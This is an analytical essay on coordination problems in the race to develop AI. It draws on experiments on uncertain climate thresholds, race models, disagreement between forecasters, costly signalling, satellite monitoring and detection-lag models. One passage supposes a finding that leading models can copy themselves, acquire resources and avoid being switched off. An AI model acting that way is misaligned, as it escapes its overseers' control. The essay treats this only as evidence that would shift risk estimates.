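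Some of the clearest evidence on how people handle an uncertain catastrophe comes from research on climate change. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, had 400 students at the University of Magdeburg play a game in groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on chips for the group. The first ten chips cost €0.10 each and the next ten cost €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Each student also had €20 that they could not spend, so that nobody went home in debt. Before buying, the students proposed a target for the group and pledged an amount of their own, knowing that neither was binding.

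Ten groups played with these rules, and eight of them avoided the catastrophe. Ten more knew only that the loss would be between €10 and €20, and all of them avoided it. Another ten knew the loss, but the threshold was equally likely to be any value from 100 to 200 chips, and a computerised spinning wheel picked the threshold after they had paid. All ten failed, as did the last ten groups, who knew neither the loss nor the threshold. Of the 20 groups with an uncertain threshold, only four bought enough chips to have any chance of reaching it, and their chances were between 7% and 20%.

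Uncertainty about the threshold weakens each player's incentive to buy chips. When the threshold is known to be 150 and the others have bought 135, a player can prevent the loss by buying a fair share of 15 chips for €6. Buying one fewer saves €1 but brings on the loss of €15. Uncertainty about the size of the loss hardly affects this calculation, because even the smallest possible loss, €10, is more than €6. But when the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200, each additional chip in that range lowers the chance of catastrophe by only one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, plus the usual €0.05, while an expensive chip costs €1. The same chip is worth €2 to the group, so the students were back in a prisoner's dilemma, although the average threshold and loss had not changed.

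Barrett's *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* sets out the theory that when the parties know the threshold for catastrophe, the danger of crossing it enforces their agreement. When the threshold is uncertain, that enforcement is lost, and talking doesn't make up for it. In an experiment, groups that knew the size of the loss but not the threshold pledged about 158 chips on average and bought 77. Groups that knew both pledged about 147 and bought 151.

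Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, calculated how much a forecaster would have to narrow the range and then tested the result. Suppose the group is about to buy enough chips to be completely safe. A player who withholds one expensive chip saves €1 and gives up €0.05, a gain of €0.95. If the range is $w$ chips wide, withholding the chip also raises the chance of losing €15 by $1/w$. Withholding therefore pays when $15/w$ is less than 0.95, or when the range is wider than about 15.8 chips.

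They report results for 500 students, again in groups of ten. The figures for the known threshold and the widest range match those of 2012, so the new evidence comes from the three ranges in between.

| Threshold | Groups that avoided the catastrophe | Players who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 for certain, and the rest with a chance of at least 30% | 80% |
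| 140 to 160 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | None, though one had a 7% chance | 18% |

Narrowing the range from 100 chips to 20 removes four-fifths of the uncertainty, but still no group succeeded. Groups began to succeed only when the range was narrowed further, to 10. A forecasting tool could therefore improve steadily for years without changing behaviour, until a small further improvement had a large effect. Barrett and Dannenberg doubted that climate science would reduce the uncertainty enough in time, because early warnings tend to arrive late and include false alarms. However, *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* reviews such experiments and reports that groups cooperate more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face none.

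### How far this applies to AI

The experiments offer a reason to be more hopeful about information than the payoff table suggests, but it may not apply to AI. In the students' game, catastrophe is certain unless the group acts, and revealing the threshold helps wherever it turns out to be. Even if the threshold is 200 chips, a full share costs €11, while missing the threshold costs €15. AI developers, unlike the students, could learn that catastrophe is too unlikely to be worth acting on.

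AI may also have no sharp threshold. The students cooperated because they knew the point at which one more step would bring disaster. If the danger from AI instead rises a little with every advance, a developer could always take one more step and add only slightly to the risk, even if everyone knew exactly how large the risk was. A finding such as "models that can do this unaided are unsafe to train further" would be closer to the students' known threshold, if it were true and developers could tell when they had reached it.

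In Barrett and Dannenberg's formula, the widest range that still supports cooperation grows in proportion to the size of the loss. If each student had stood to lose €150 instead of €15, the limit would have been about 158 chips, and even the range from 100 to 200 would have been narrow enough for cooperation. People who expect an AI disaster to kill them might therefore cooperate despite great uncertainty about where the danger begins, while a company that can lose only its business has less reason to cooperate.

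Other differences are harder to weigh. The students knew the odds of every possible threshold, but AI developers do not. The students also chose once, without seeing what the others did, whereas developers can respond to each other over months. And each of the ten students controlled a tenth of the solution, while the leading one or two AI companies may decide the outcome. I don't expect the figure of 15.8 to have a counterpart in AI, but the reasoning behind it should still apply: uncertainty about where the danger begins weakens each party's belief that its own restraint will make the difference.

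### Racing when the risk is known

In a more recent experiment, players knew the risk exactly, and a large increase in it barely affected them. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026, *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*) paired people online and asked each to run a company in a technology race. In every round, a player chose either safe development, which moved the company forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps and paid more immediately. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round. The player ahead at the end won a prize worth £2, and tied players split it.

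Unsafe choices increased the risk that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. For a player who chose unsafe development in every round, the risk was 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. A player who did so in half the rounds had half that risk. Of 471 people recruited, 340 finished, and the main analysis covers 338.

Fernández Domingos and Han registered two predictions in advance, and neither came true. Players made unsafe choices about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and a separate test of their willingness to gamble did not predict how they played. The first result is more surprising because the higher risk should have changed how people played. In a simplified version of the game with four strategies, always choosing unsafe development is an equilibrium at 60%, but at 90% the only equilibrium is to start safely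 and then copy the rival.

The researchers added the 10% group after seeing that people were not playing as their model predicted. Its players differed from the other two groups, but the paper is inconsistent about how. One caption reports more unsafe play at the higher risks, while the test statistics and regressions indicate less. The second reading fits the rest of the paper better, though the difference is not statistically significant in the regressions.

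The rival's previous choice did seem to matter. The odds that a player would make an unsafe choice were roughly twice as high if the rival had just made one. Players who had chosen unsafe development in the first round also tended to do so later. Both findings are exploratory. The researchers looked for them after their predictions had failed, and warn against reading them as cause and effect.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title, that of falling behind, is even weaker. Players who were behind made more unsafe choices when both sides had just played safely, but the result is significant in only one of the two full regressions. When a player's own last choice was unsafe, the estimated effect is reversed. I would put more weight on the effect of the rival's conduct than on that of falling behind.

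The experiment also leaves out shared danger, the feature of AI that matters most here. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk. Players might have paid more attention to a shared danger, since each would have had reason to fear the other's choices as well as their own. Small prizes may also have made people careless. Still, it would be rash to assume that developers will act on a risk estimate just because it changes their best choice in theory.

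### Why sceptics and worriers stay apart

A shared estimate of the danger might help if people who disagree about AI can be brought to accept one. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an attempt to do this in the spring of 2023. The participants were 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments), and 11 specialists who were worried about AI. Each estimated the chance that by 2100 AI would cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover.

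They then spent eight weeks reading, debating online and talking one to one, often with a moderator. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median worrier 31. The sceptics' median estimate went from 0.1% to 0.12%, and the worriers' from 25% to 20%. The debate explained little of even this small change. Six worriers lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because governments and the public had begun to respond to AI.

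Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result, because each side could summarise the other's arguments well. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. They disagreed about how quickly AI would then displace humans as the main force shaping the future. The median worrier expected this by 2045, and the median sceptic by 2450. The sceptics saw a 30% chance, and the worriers a 40% chance, that AI would cause some severe harm within the next thousand years, such as extinction or a halving of the population.

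These dates reflected different habits of thought. The sceptics started from the fact that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted long chains of theoretical argument. The worriers started from the fact that many large mammals died out after humans arrived. A reader replying to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, a summary of the study, suggested that the worriers have to rely on theory, because anyone who predicts a break with history must explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can simply point to the record. Another reader answered that long arguments about the future are still usually wrong, and that failing to persuade good forecasters is a bad sign.

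The study was small, and Rosenberg and colleagues chose participants for their strong disagreement, so it may understate how far ordinary executives or officials would move. But in a survey of scholars who had worked with their opponents on other subjects, described in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, only about 34% reported that beliefs had shifted, while 24% said they had not and 41% said it was complicated.

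The results of an earlier forecasting tournament with 169 participants do not settle the disagreement. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that superforecasters and specialists did about equally well overall on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Both groups were also sometimes badly wrong in the same direction. For example, the superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and the specialists in 2030, but AI systems reached that standard in 2025.

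Since then, the two kinds of forecaster have moved closer together on how much AI will matter. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey in which people rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where 8 is comparable to electricity. Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, the average expected rating rose from 7.50 to 7.89 among superforecasters and from 7.86 to 8.06 among experts, which roughly halved the gap. This happened without an organized debate between the groups, so events may have persuaded them more than eight weeks of debate did in 2023. However, the ratings cover only the size of AI's impact, and people who expect AI to be as important as electricity can still disagree about whether it will kill them.

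### What evidence would move both sides

Rosenberg and colleagues also asked the participants what would change their minds by 2030. One of the best candidates was a finding that leading models could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being switched off in the real world. The finding would have to come from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar body. The median sceptic thought such a finding only 1% likely, but said it would raise their estimate of catastrophe from 0.1% to 1%. The median worrier thought it 25% likely. If it had not happened by 2030, the worriers would be a little reassured.

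On average, though, learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap between the two sides. Most other evidence would change only one side's estimates. If experts agreed on a way, in principle, to make AI pursue the goals its developers intend, the median worrier's estimate would fall from 25% to 2%, and the median sceptic's would not change. If AI killed large numbers of people in two separate incidents, the second worse than the first, the median sceptic's estimate would rise to 1.3%. Faster economic growth, which people often cite as a sign of how far AI has come, would not change the median estimate in either group.

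Each group also said it would learn a great deal if people on its own side changed their minds. The sceptics would take notice if superforecasters became more worried, and the worriers if well-known safety researchers became less worried. A forecast from only one camp may therefore fail to persuade the other, however good it is. Tests have a better chance of persuading both sides, because both can watch them, but people can still disagree about what a result implies. In METR's *Forecasting Impacts of AI Acceleration* (2025), eight experts and ten superforecasters considered what hypothetical results would mean for the speed of progress. METR commissioned the survey because some people expect AI that can automate AI research to transform the economy, while others doubt it.

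But the parties may not need to agree on what is likely. A sceptic who thinks there is only a 1% chance of a finding like METR's expects to lose very little by promising to slow down if it happens, while a worrier who thinks the chance is 25% would value that promise highly. Their disagreement makes such a deal easier to strike. The sceptic would still have to keep the promise, and might not want to if they put the danger at only 1% even after the finding.

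### Would a different estimate change the choice?

This cause applies if a credible change in the risk estimate would change a decision-maker's best choice. Testing for it requires finding the estimate at which the decision-maker would switch from racing to slowing down, assuming the rival slowed down too.

For a company in the payoff table, that point is 29%. If the decision-maker counts the disaster as a further loss of $L$, the point is $4/(14+L)$, or about 0.4% for a loss of 1,000. Suppose an alarming test raises a sceptic's estimate from 0.1% to 1%. That would change the sceptic's decision if they count the disaster as a loss of 1,000, because the estimate has passed 0.4%, but not if they think like a shareholder, because it is still well below 29%.

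The same calculation shows when resolving a disagreement about the danger would not change what developers do. At a switching point of 0.4%, developers who put the danger at 1% and 25% would both slow down if the other did. One of the sceptics in the 2023 study said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". At a switching point of 29%, the same two developers would both race. Disagreement can be the binding cause only if the switching point lies between the two estimates, or if the parties have different switching points.

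The estimate also has to be of the danger that racing adds, which is what a developer deciding whether to race needs to know. In most surveys, people estimate the total danger instead. In the study by Rosenberg and colleagues, the median worrier put the chance of catastrophe at 9% if there were an enforced international pause of at least six months by 2030, and at about 22% if there were not. The sceptics' figures were 0.09% and 0.10%. The worriers' 13-point difference is closer to what a worried developer needs, but it probably overstates the effect of a pause, because a world that could agree on one would be safer in other ways.

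B also has good reason to doubt a warning from A, because A can gain by exaggerating the danger. If A knows that the danger is 10% but persuades B that it is 40%, B may slow down while A races and collects 12.6. An estimate is more likely to change both parties' choices if it comes from somebody who gains nothing from the race, and if each party can see that the other believes it.

One can ask each developer what it would do if it put the danger at 5%, and at 50%, and could see its rival slowing down. One can also ask what finding would move it from one estimate to the other. If it would race at both figures, a better estimate of the danger will not slow it down. The 2026 experiment is a reason to check the answers against what the developer did the last time a test went badly.

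## When rivals hide what they can do and what they intend

Developers who agree about the danger may still misjudge each other's capabilities and intentions. Developer A may think developer B is about to overtake it when B is far behind, or that B would exploit a slowdown when in fact B would join one. B knows the truth in both cases, but A has little reason to believe B, because B could gain by lying.

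A developer may exaggerate its progress to discourage rivals and attract investors, or hide it to avoid provoking rivals into speeding up. Fearon found both kinds of motive in the history of war. Before Japan and Russia went to war in 1904, many Russians underestimated the Japanese army, perhaps because it kept its strength secret. Britain, as Japan's ally, had a more accurate view. Japan could not correct the Russians without helping them prepare. In July 1914, according to one historian Fearon cites, the German chancellor tried to convince Britain that Germany was working to prevent a war, so that Britain would stay neutral if one came.

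A well-placed observer could have seen the capability Japan was hiding, but not the intention the chancellor was hiding. In AI, a developer's capabilities include its chips, staff and unreleased models. The intention that matters most is whether it would keep to a slowdown that its rivals had joined.

A developer can prove it has a capability by demonstrating it, since a less advanced developer cannot fake a model that solves problems no other model can. But a demonstration shows only the minimum the developer can do. A nervous rival wants to know whether the developer has something better in reserve, and it is much harder to prove that there is nothing.

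### How much trust a slowdown needs

In the payoff table, A should slow down only if it is more than 60% sure that B will too when the chance of disaster is 40%, but it needs to be only 40% sure when the chance is 50%. A's trust is misplaced if it slows down while B races, and its suspicion is needless if it races while B slows down. At a 40% chance of disaster, misplaced trust lowers A's payoff by 2.4 and needless suspicion lowers it by 1.6. At 50%, the losses are 2 and 3. Greater danger reduces the trust A needs because a developer that races alone is more likely to destroy what it has won.

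Now suppose that A and B would each slow down if the other did, but each thinks there is only a 50% chance that the other is willing to do the same. At a 40% chance of disaster, both race and get 4.8, when they could have had 10. Both judge the danger correctly, and neither wants to take advantage of the other. If each could prove its willingness and see that the other believed the proof, they could both slow down. Mistaken beliefs about intentions are then the binding cause of the race. At a 50% chance of disaster, the same doubts would not stop them from slowing down, as long as each expected a willing rival to risk slowing down too.

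### Signals that a racer would not send

Game theorists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether or not it is true. Rivals have some reason to believe cheap talk when they will meet again in similar situations, because a liar may lose a useful reputation. They have much less reason to believe it when one deception could win the whole race. A costly signal is an action that proves a party's intentions because a party with other intentions would have had too much to lose by taking it.

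Kydd (2000) showed in *Trust, Reassurance, and Cooperation* that such signals can reassure a suspicious state if trustworthy states are more willing than untrustworthy ones to take risks to achieve mutual cooperation. A gesture is therefore not convincing just because it requires a sacrifice.

Suppose that, in the payoff table, an exploiter would get 20 rather than the usual 14 from racing alone without a disaster. With a 40% chance of disaster, racing alone is worth 12 to it, so it prefers that to a shared slowdown worth 10. Now suppose a willing developer tries to prove that it is not an exploiter by giving up something valuable, such as a profitable product launch. If this persuades its rival to slow down, then before counting the sacrifice, the willing developer gains 5.2, the difference between 10 and the 4.8 it would get if both raced. An exploiter that made the same sacrifice would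 gain 7.2, the difference between 12 and 4.8. Any sacrifice worthwhile for a willing developer would therefore also be worthwhile for an exploiter, so the rival could not use it to tell them apart.

The result changes if the rival can catch an exploiter in time. Suppose the rival notices the deception after a tenth of the race and starts racing again, and that payoffs build up evenly. The exploiter then gets 12 for a tenth of the time and 4.8 for the rest, an average of about 5.5, which is only 0.7 more than it would get from racing openly. A sacrifice worth 2 would now be convincing, because a willing developer would make it and an exploiter would not. Monitoring can therefore help before anyone breaks an agreement, by making the parties' opening gestures believable.

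In the late 1980s, Mikhail Gorbachev took major steps to disengage the Soviet Union from Europe, many without asking for anything in return. A leader who still hoped to expand would have given up too much by doing this, and the steps eventually persuaded even very suspicious Americans that he did not. Anthropic's decision to put off training its next model until at least January is a much smaller gesture. Its value as a signal depends on how much the delay would have set back a company that meant to race. A company that needed the time anyway, perhaps to install new chips, could have announced the same delay.

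Scholars disagree about how often this kind of reassurance is possible. Yoder and Haynes (2020), who tested Kydd's model in laboratory experiments, describe one camp that thinks states must always assume the worst about each other, and another that thinks a well-meaning state should always be able to find a gesture that gives up enough to be credible but not so much that it is too risky to make. In an AI race, reassurance depends largely on whether small steps are available. A company can delay one product or admit one outside inspector and wait for a response. If the only way to prove good faith were to stop all development for a year, few companies would try it.

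Honest mistakes can also increase suspicion. *Mistrust, Misperception, and Misunderstanding* (Acemoglu and Wolitzky, 2025) describes models in which misperceptions lead to eventual cooperation if they are public, but can trap the parties in conflict if they are private. A simple case suggests why. Suppose A mistakes routine work at B's data centre for the start of a sprint and speeds up in response. If B knows what A got wrong, it can explain and carry on as before. Otherwise, B sees A speed up for no apparent reason and does the same. A shared record of what each side thought it saw might prevent this, even if it contained some errors.

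### When knowing a rival's strength adds to the danger

Proof of good intentions helps in all these examples, but proof of capability helps less reliably, because a developer that learns how close its rival is may cut more corners.

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2013), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman modelled a race in which each team starts with a random level of capability and then chooses a level of safety, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its level of safety. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI, and the chance of avoiding a disaster equals that team's level of safety. A success is worth 1 to the winner and $1-e$ to the losers, where $e$ is the enmity between teams. A disaster is worth 0 to everybody.

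Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1. If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety at half that capability, up to the maximum of 1. If both capabilities are public, the leader sets its safety equal to its lead, again up to 1. The table applies these rules to two pairs of teams.

| Capabilities of the two teams | Chance of disaster if each knows only its own | Chance of disaster if each knows both |
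|---|---|---|
| 1.6 and 1.4 | 20% | 80% |
| 1.2 and 0.2 | 40% | None |

When the teams are close, disclosure makes the race four times as dangerous, because the leader learns that it could lose by being careful. A leader that learns it is far ahead can be careful and still win, so in that case disclosure removes the danger.

The average effect of disclosure depends on which kind of pair is more common and on how much the teams dislike each other. If capabilities range from 0 to 2, the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* give an average risk of 33% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when both capabilities are public. With an enmity of 0.5 and capabilities from 0 to 1, disclosure instead lowers the average risk from 56% to 42%. In both cases, teams that didn't even know their own capability would take full precautions.

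Armstrong and colleagues assumed that the team with the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck. In their model, two states compete, and the chance that state $i$ beats state $j$ is

$$\frac{e^{mk_i}}{e^{mk_i}+e^{mk_j}}$$

Here $k$ is a state's capability minus its safety, $e$ is the mathematical constant rather than enmity, and $m$ measures how decisive a small lead is. A state with a lead of 0.2 wins 55% of the time if $m$ is 1, 77% if $m$ is 6 and 98% if $m$ is 20.

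In the main example, with high enmity, public knowledge of capabilities makes the race safer when $m$ is below about 6 and more dangerous above that. When $m$ is low, a small lead makes little difference, so the leader has little reason to cut corners even if its rival is close. Weak states also learn that they are weak, which discourages them from gambling on a late push to catch up. When $m$ is high, a small lead almost guarantees victory, so two states that learn they are evenly matched will both cut corners.

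Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to become more decisive as the science becomes clearer. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb would need ranged from a pound to 44 tons, so no government could tell what an extra year of effort would achieve. By 1942 the range was far narrower, and the United States could forecast fairly well when it would have a bomb. On this view, publishing each rival's progress is most likely to help early in a race or when one side is far ahead, and most likely to do harm near the end, when hostile rivals are almost level.

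Neither model justifies keeping everything secret, because both leave out agreements. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that information has another use when states can agree to respond to each other's conduct. Rivals who learned that they were evenly matched might race faster, but they might also find it easier to accept equal terms. Still, the models imply that a tool for measuring capabilities could backfire if nothing is in place to turn its findings into an agreement.

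### What satellites changed

In October 1957, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". Emery-Xu and colleagues report that the US Air Force privately believed the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles and could have hundreds by 1959. Khrushchev hoped the United States would give up the contest and accept his demands, but it rushed to catch up even though it was not behind.

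Satellites then began to show what weapons the Soviet Union really had. The American Corona satellites took photographs from orbit and dropped the film back to Earth. According to the encyclopedia entry *Satellites, Spy*, the first 12 attempts failed, but the programme began to succeed with the thirteenth, in August 1960. *Cold War in Space* (Muszyński-Sulima, 2023) argues that reconnaissance satellites ended the intelligence shortage of the early Cold War. By 1961, the United States had learned that the Soviet Union had only 4 intercontinental missiles, compared with 40 American ones.

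But the United States kept building, and it had more than 1,000 of these missiles by 1965, so the false estimate was probably not the only cause of the race. The estimate may well have started the build-up, but by the time the satellites corrected it, other motives were strong enough to sustain the build-up.

Something similar happened with the atomic bomb. Albert Einstein, who had urged the American government to act, later said that he would have done nothing for the bomb had he known that Germany would fail to build one. Yet, as Emery-Xu and colleagues note, the Manhattan Project kept taking unnecessary risks even after it was clear that Germany would lose the war. If these cases are a guide, it is best to correct a mistaken belief about a rival before factories, budgets and careers depend on it.

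Two other cases fit the warning that accurate information can speed up a race. The United States had given its satellite programme a low priority because it underestimated Soviet progress. After the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in 1957, the United States hurried and put its own satellite into orbit four months later. South Africa, by contrast, secretly built six nuclear weapons between 1979 and 1990, and its rivals did not respond with programmes of their own. Emery-Xu and colleagues picked these cases to illustrate their model, so the cases are weaker evidence than a study of many countries would be.

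The political scientists Bryan Early and Erik Gartzke compared data on which countries had reconnaissance satellites with data on military disputes between states from 1950 to 2010. Countries with satellites were significantly less likely to suffer a major attack by another state, even after accounting for national power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries. Their 2021 summary of the study for the Lowy Institute does not give the size of the effect.

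Early and Gartzke think satellites have this effect because countries know about the surveillance. A secret agent's discovery is useful only until the enemy learns of it and fixes the weakness, so a government is tempted to keep the secret and attack. With satellites, a country can know it is being watched and still be unable to hide an army. A would-be attacker knows it has lost surprise, and the defender has less reason to strike first out of fear. An AI tool that publishes its findings may therefore calm a race, while the same tool used by a single intelligence agency would not.

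The study has limits as evidence about AI. It measures attacks, and a country can race without attacking anyone. Countries that can afford satellites may differ from others in ways the statistics don't account for. Good commercial images, which let almost anyone watch, became widely available only around 2000, so the data include only about ten years of such images.

A second article by Early and Gartzke, published by Good Authority shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, shows how seeing a rival's capabilities differs from knowing its intentions. Satellites had revealed the Russian troops near the border, and Vladimir Putin did not deny that they were there, only that they were preparing to invade. Early and Gartzke wrote that satellites can show what is happening but not why, and suggested that the loss of surprise might make Putin hesitate. Russia invaded anyway. One war does not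 refute a pattern found over 60 years, but in this case everyone could see the army and still disagree about its purpose.

### Is China racing?

The American debate about China shows the same gap between capability and intention. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify four assumptions behind the view that the United States must race to AGI. One is that a rival is racing or soon will be. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build AGI. The government's later AI Action Plan called it imperative that the United States and its allies win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubted in 2025 that a race to AGI was under way.

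Much of what each side says about the AI race is easy to say whether or not it is true. OpenAI, for example, has argued that certain copyright rules would harm America's chances against China. That may be true, but a company that simply disliked the rules could make the same argument. eWeek's *China's AI Industry Confronts Compute Gap With US* (2026) reports that Chinese technology leaders played down their chances of overtaking the United States at the start of 2026. They may have been frank, but a company that hoped to avoid tighter American export controls would also have had reason to sound modest. Other Chinese claims suggest more strength. Meituan says it trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese-made chips, and Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether it could have done so.

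Physical evidence is harder to fake. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) uses satellite images to track the growth of a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia. Blurred colours on the cooling fans suggest that they are turning, and water vapour above the towers suggests that the chips below are running. Epoch AI combines signs like these with company statements and a model of the cooling equipment to estimate that the site has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, up from 19,000 in June 2025.

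Huawei's total chip output is a broader measure of China's capacity than any single site. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much advanced memory as it could get at home in 2028, it would produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia. But RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) predicted that Chinese models would match American ones within the year, even though the United States had far more chips.

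The choice of measure matters because, in the two models of disclosure, knowledge of the other side is most likely to make a leader cut corners when rivals are almost level. Test scores alone show the two rivals almost level, but somebody who counts chips sees a wide gap and might conclude that the United States can be more careful. A tool that published only the scores could therefore make the race more dangerous even if every score were correct. But in these models, how careful the leader is depends on its lead over whoever is second. If that is another American company, evidence that China is far behind will do little to ease the pressure on the leader.

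None of this settles whether China is racing. China has far fewer chips than the United States, which could mean that it does not want to race or that it wants to but cannot get more chips. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* describes a national network, launched in 2022, that pools computing power from across the country, with a target of more than 300 exaflops by 2025. This suggests that the government takes computing power very seriously, but it could want that power for ordinary industry as well as for AGI. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government cannot know how China uses its computing power without better information about who the customers are.

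The shortage of chips also makes it harder for China to show convincingly that it is holding back. Others could see restraint if a country with plenty of chips left many of them idle, but a country short of chips goes slowly whatever it intends, so its slowness is little evidence of restraint. To reassure Washington, China would have to do something that a racing government would refuse to do, such as letting foreign inspectors see what its largest clusters are training. The United States has enough chips to show restraint by leaving some idle, but it would have to believe that China would respond.

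### Would the truth change anything?

Two questions can test whether private information is keeping a race going. Does one side know something it would reveal if the other side could believe it? If so, would the other side then act differently?

Suppose B is willing to slow down and would gladly prove it. A would slow down if it were more than 60% sure that B was willing, but it is only 50% sure. B might then invite an inspector, or make a sacrifice that a rival planning to exploit A's slowdown would not make. A tool that verified B's claim could end the race, as long as B had the same assurance about A.

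If B would rather keep the fact hidden, as Khrushchev did, a tool that depends on B's cooperation won't reveal it, but one that works from outside, like a satellite, still might. It is then worth checking how A would react, because A might slow down if it learns that B is far behind but race harder if it learns that B is level with it.

Knowing a rival's capabilities and intentions often would not change the decision to race. In the payoff table, when the chance of disaster is 10%, A races even if it is certain that B will slow down, so proof of B's good faith would only show A that it could win. One test is to ask decision-makers what they would do if they learned that their rival was two years behind, or had sincerely resolved to stop. If American officials would continue at full speed in either case, their beliefs about China are not keeping the United States in the race.

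## Whether a rival's slowdown can be seen in time

A developer that proves its good faith today could still change its mind next year, so a slowdown also depends on what the parties can see after it begins.

Suppose A and B promise to slow down when the chance of disaster is 10%. In the payoff table this is a prisoner's dilemma, because A gets 10 if both keep the promise and 12.6 if it alone races. But once B finds out that A is racing, B will race too, and A will then get only 7.2. If payoffs build up evenly, A gains by cheating only if more than about 52% of the remaining payoffs arrive before B responds. If B would respond sooner than that, A does better to keep its promise, even though no court would punish A for breaking it.

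Monitoring can therefore help with commitment, even though it supplies only information. If the information arrives early enough, the parties can enforce a promise to slow down by threatening to race if a rival breaks it. This depends on the detection lag, the time between a rival's change of pace and others learning of it. The promise is hardest to enforce near the end of a race, because a developer that cheats just before the finish has little left to lose when its rival responds.

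### How slow the news can be

In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh calculate how long a lag two firms can tolerate between one stopping and the other finding out. Stopping is permanent in this model, and news of it reaches the rival at rate $\omega$, so the average lag is $1/\omega$. Until the news arrives, a firm that has stopped looks the same as one that is still racing.

As before, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the rates at which a firm's own progress raises its profits and its rival's progress lowers them, and $r$ is the discount rate. While either firm is racing, there is a constant hazard $\lambda$, which is greater than $\alpha$, so a firm that knows its rival has stopped wants to stop too. Per unit of current profit, racing together forever is worth

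$$R = \frac{1}{r+\lambda-\alpha+\beta}$$

A firm that stops first gives up its own growth. Until the news arrives, its rival's progress eats into its profits and a disaster can still happen. Once the news arrives, the rival stops, the danger ends, and the firm's profits stay level forever, which is worth $1/r$ per unit of profit. Stopping first is therefore worth

$$S = \frac{1+\omega/r}{r+\lambda+\beta+\omega}$$

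Setting $S$ equal to $R$ and cancelling the terms that appear on both sides leaves $\omega(\lambda-\alpha+\beta)/r = \alpha$. The threshold is therefore

$$\bar\omega = \frac{r\alpha}{\lambda-\alpha+\beta}$$

If news travels faster than this, a firm does better to stop first, even if its rival will race until it hears that the firm has stopped. Both firms then eventually stop in every equilibrium. If news travels more slowly, endless racing can also be an equilibrium, although stopping together remains one.

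With $r = 0.1$, $\lambda = 1$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the threshold is 1/15, so endless racing can sustain itself if the average lag is more than 15 units of time. That limit is surprisingly long, because if a unit is a year, each year of racing carries a 63% chance of disaster, and with an average lag of 15 years, the news has only a 1 in 16 chance of arriving before a disaster. Stopping first is still worth the risk because a joint stop is worth 10 years of current profits, while racing forever is worth less than 1.2 years of them.

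However, the figure of 15 is a poor guide to real monitoring. In the model, the news sometimes arrives almost immediately by chance, which is largely why the limit is so high. If the lag were fixed, the limit would be about 2.3 units. The example also assumes that the firms are patient and the technology is extremely dangerous. With a discount rate of 0.5 and a hazard of 0.6, the limit on the average lag falls from 15 units to 1.4.

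Fast news does not end the race at once, because each firm would rather stop second and keep advancing until it learns that the other has stopped. Both may therefore hold out for a while, but holding out gains a firm only the progress it makes during the lag before that news arrives, and racing harms both firms for as long as it continues. Fudenberg and Koh show that when news is fast, the expected delay in stopping shrinks roughly in proportion to the lag.

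### When the rival might never stop

So far, each firm has known that its rival would stop on hearing the news. Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that the rival might be a type that never stops, whatever it learns. They call this type "crazy" and the other "rational", but a government that believed it had to win no matter the consequences would behave like the "crazy" type.

If two firms are willing to stop, one can now stop first and hope the other follows, or both can stop on a date that each expects the other to keep. A firm that stops first must trust its rival enough to risk being left behind. Stopping together carries the same risk, and it also tempts each firm to continue past the date until it has proof that the other has stopped.

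Faster news of a rival's slowdown makes stopping first more attractive, because a willing rival will follow sooner. But it also makes waiting for proof less risky, because a firm that waits spends less time in a dangerous race before it learns whether its rival has stopped. If both firms wait for proof, both keep racing because neither has seen the other stop.

The table applies their formulas to the figures used above. Trust is the probability that the rival is willing to stop. The last column is for a firm that puts that probability at 8.3% (odds of 0.09).

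| Average lag | Trust needed to stop together | Trust needed to stop first | At 8.3% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 units | 6.9% | 30.1% | The firms may stop together or race forever |
| 2 units | 8.7% | 17.4% | They race forever |
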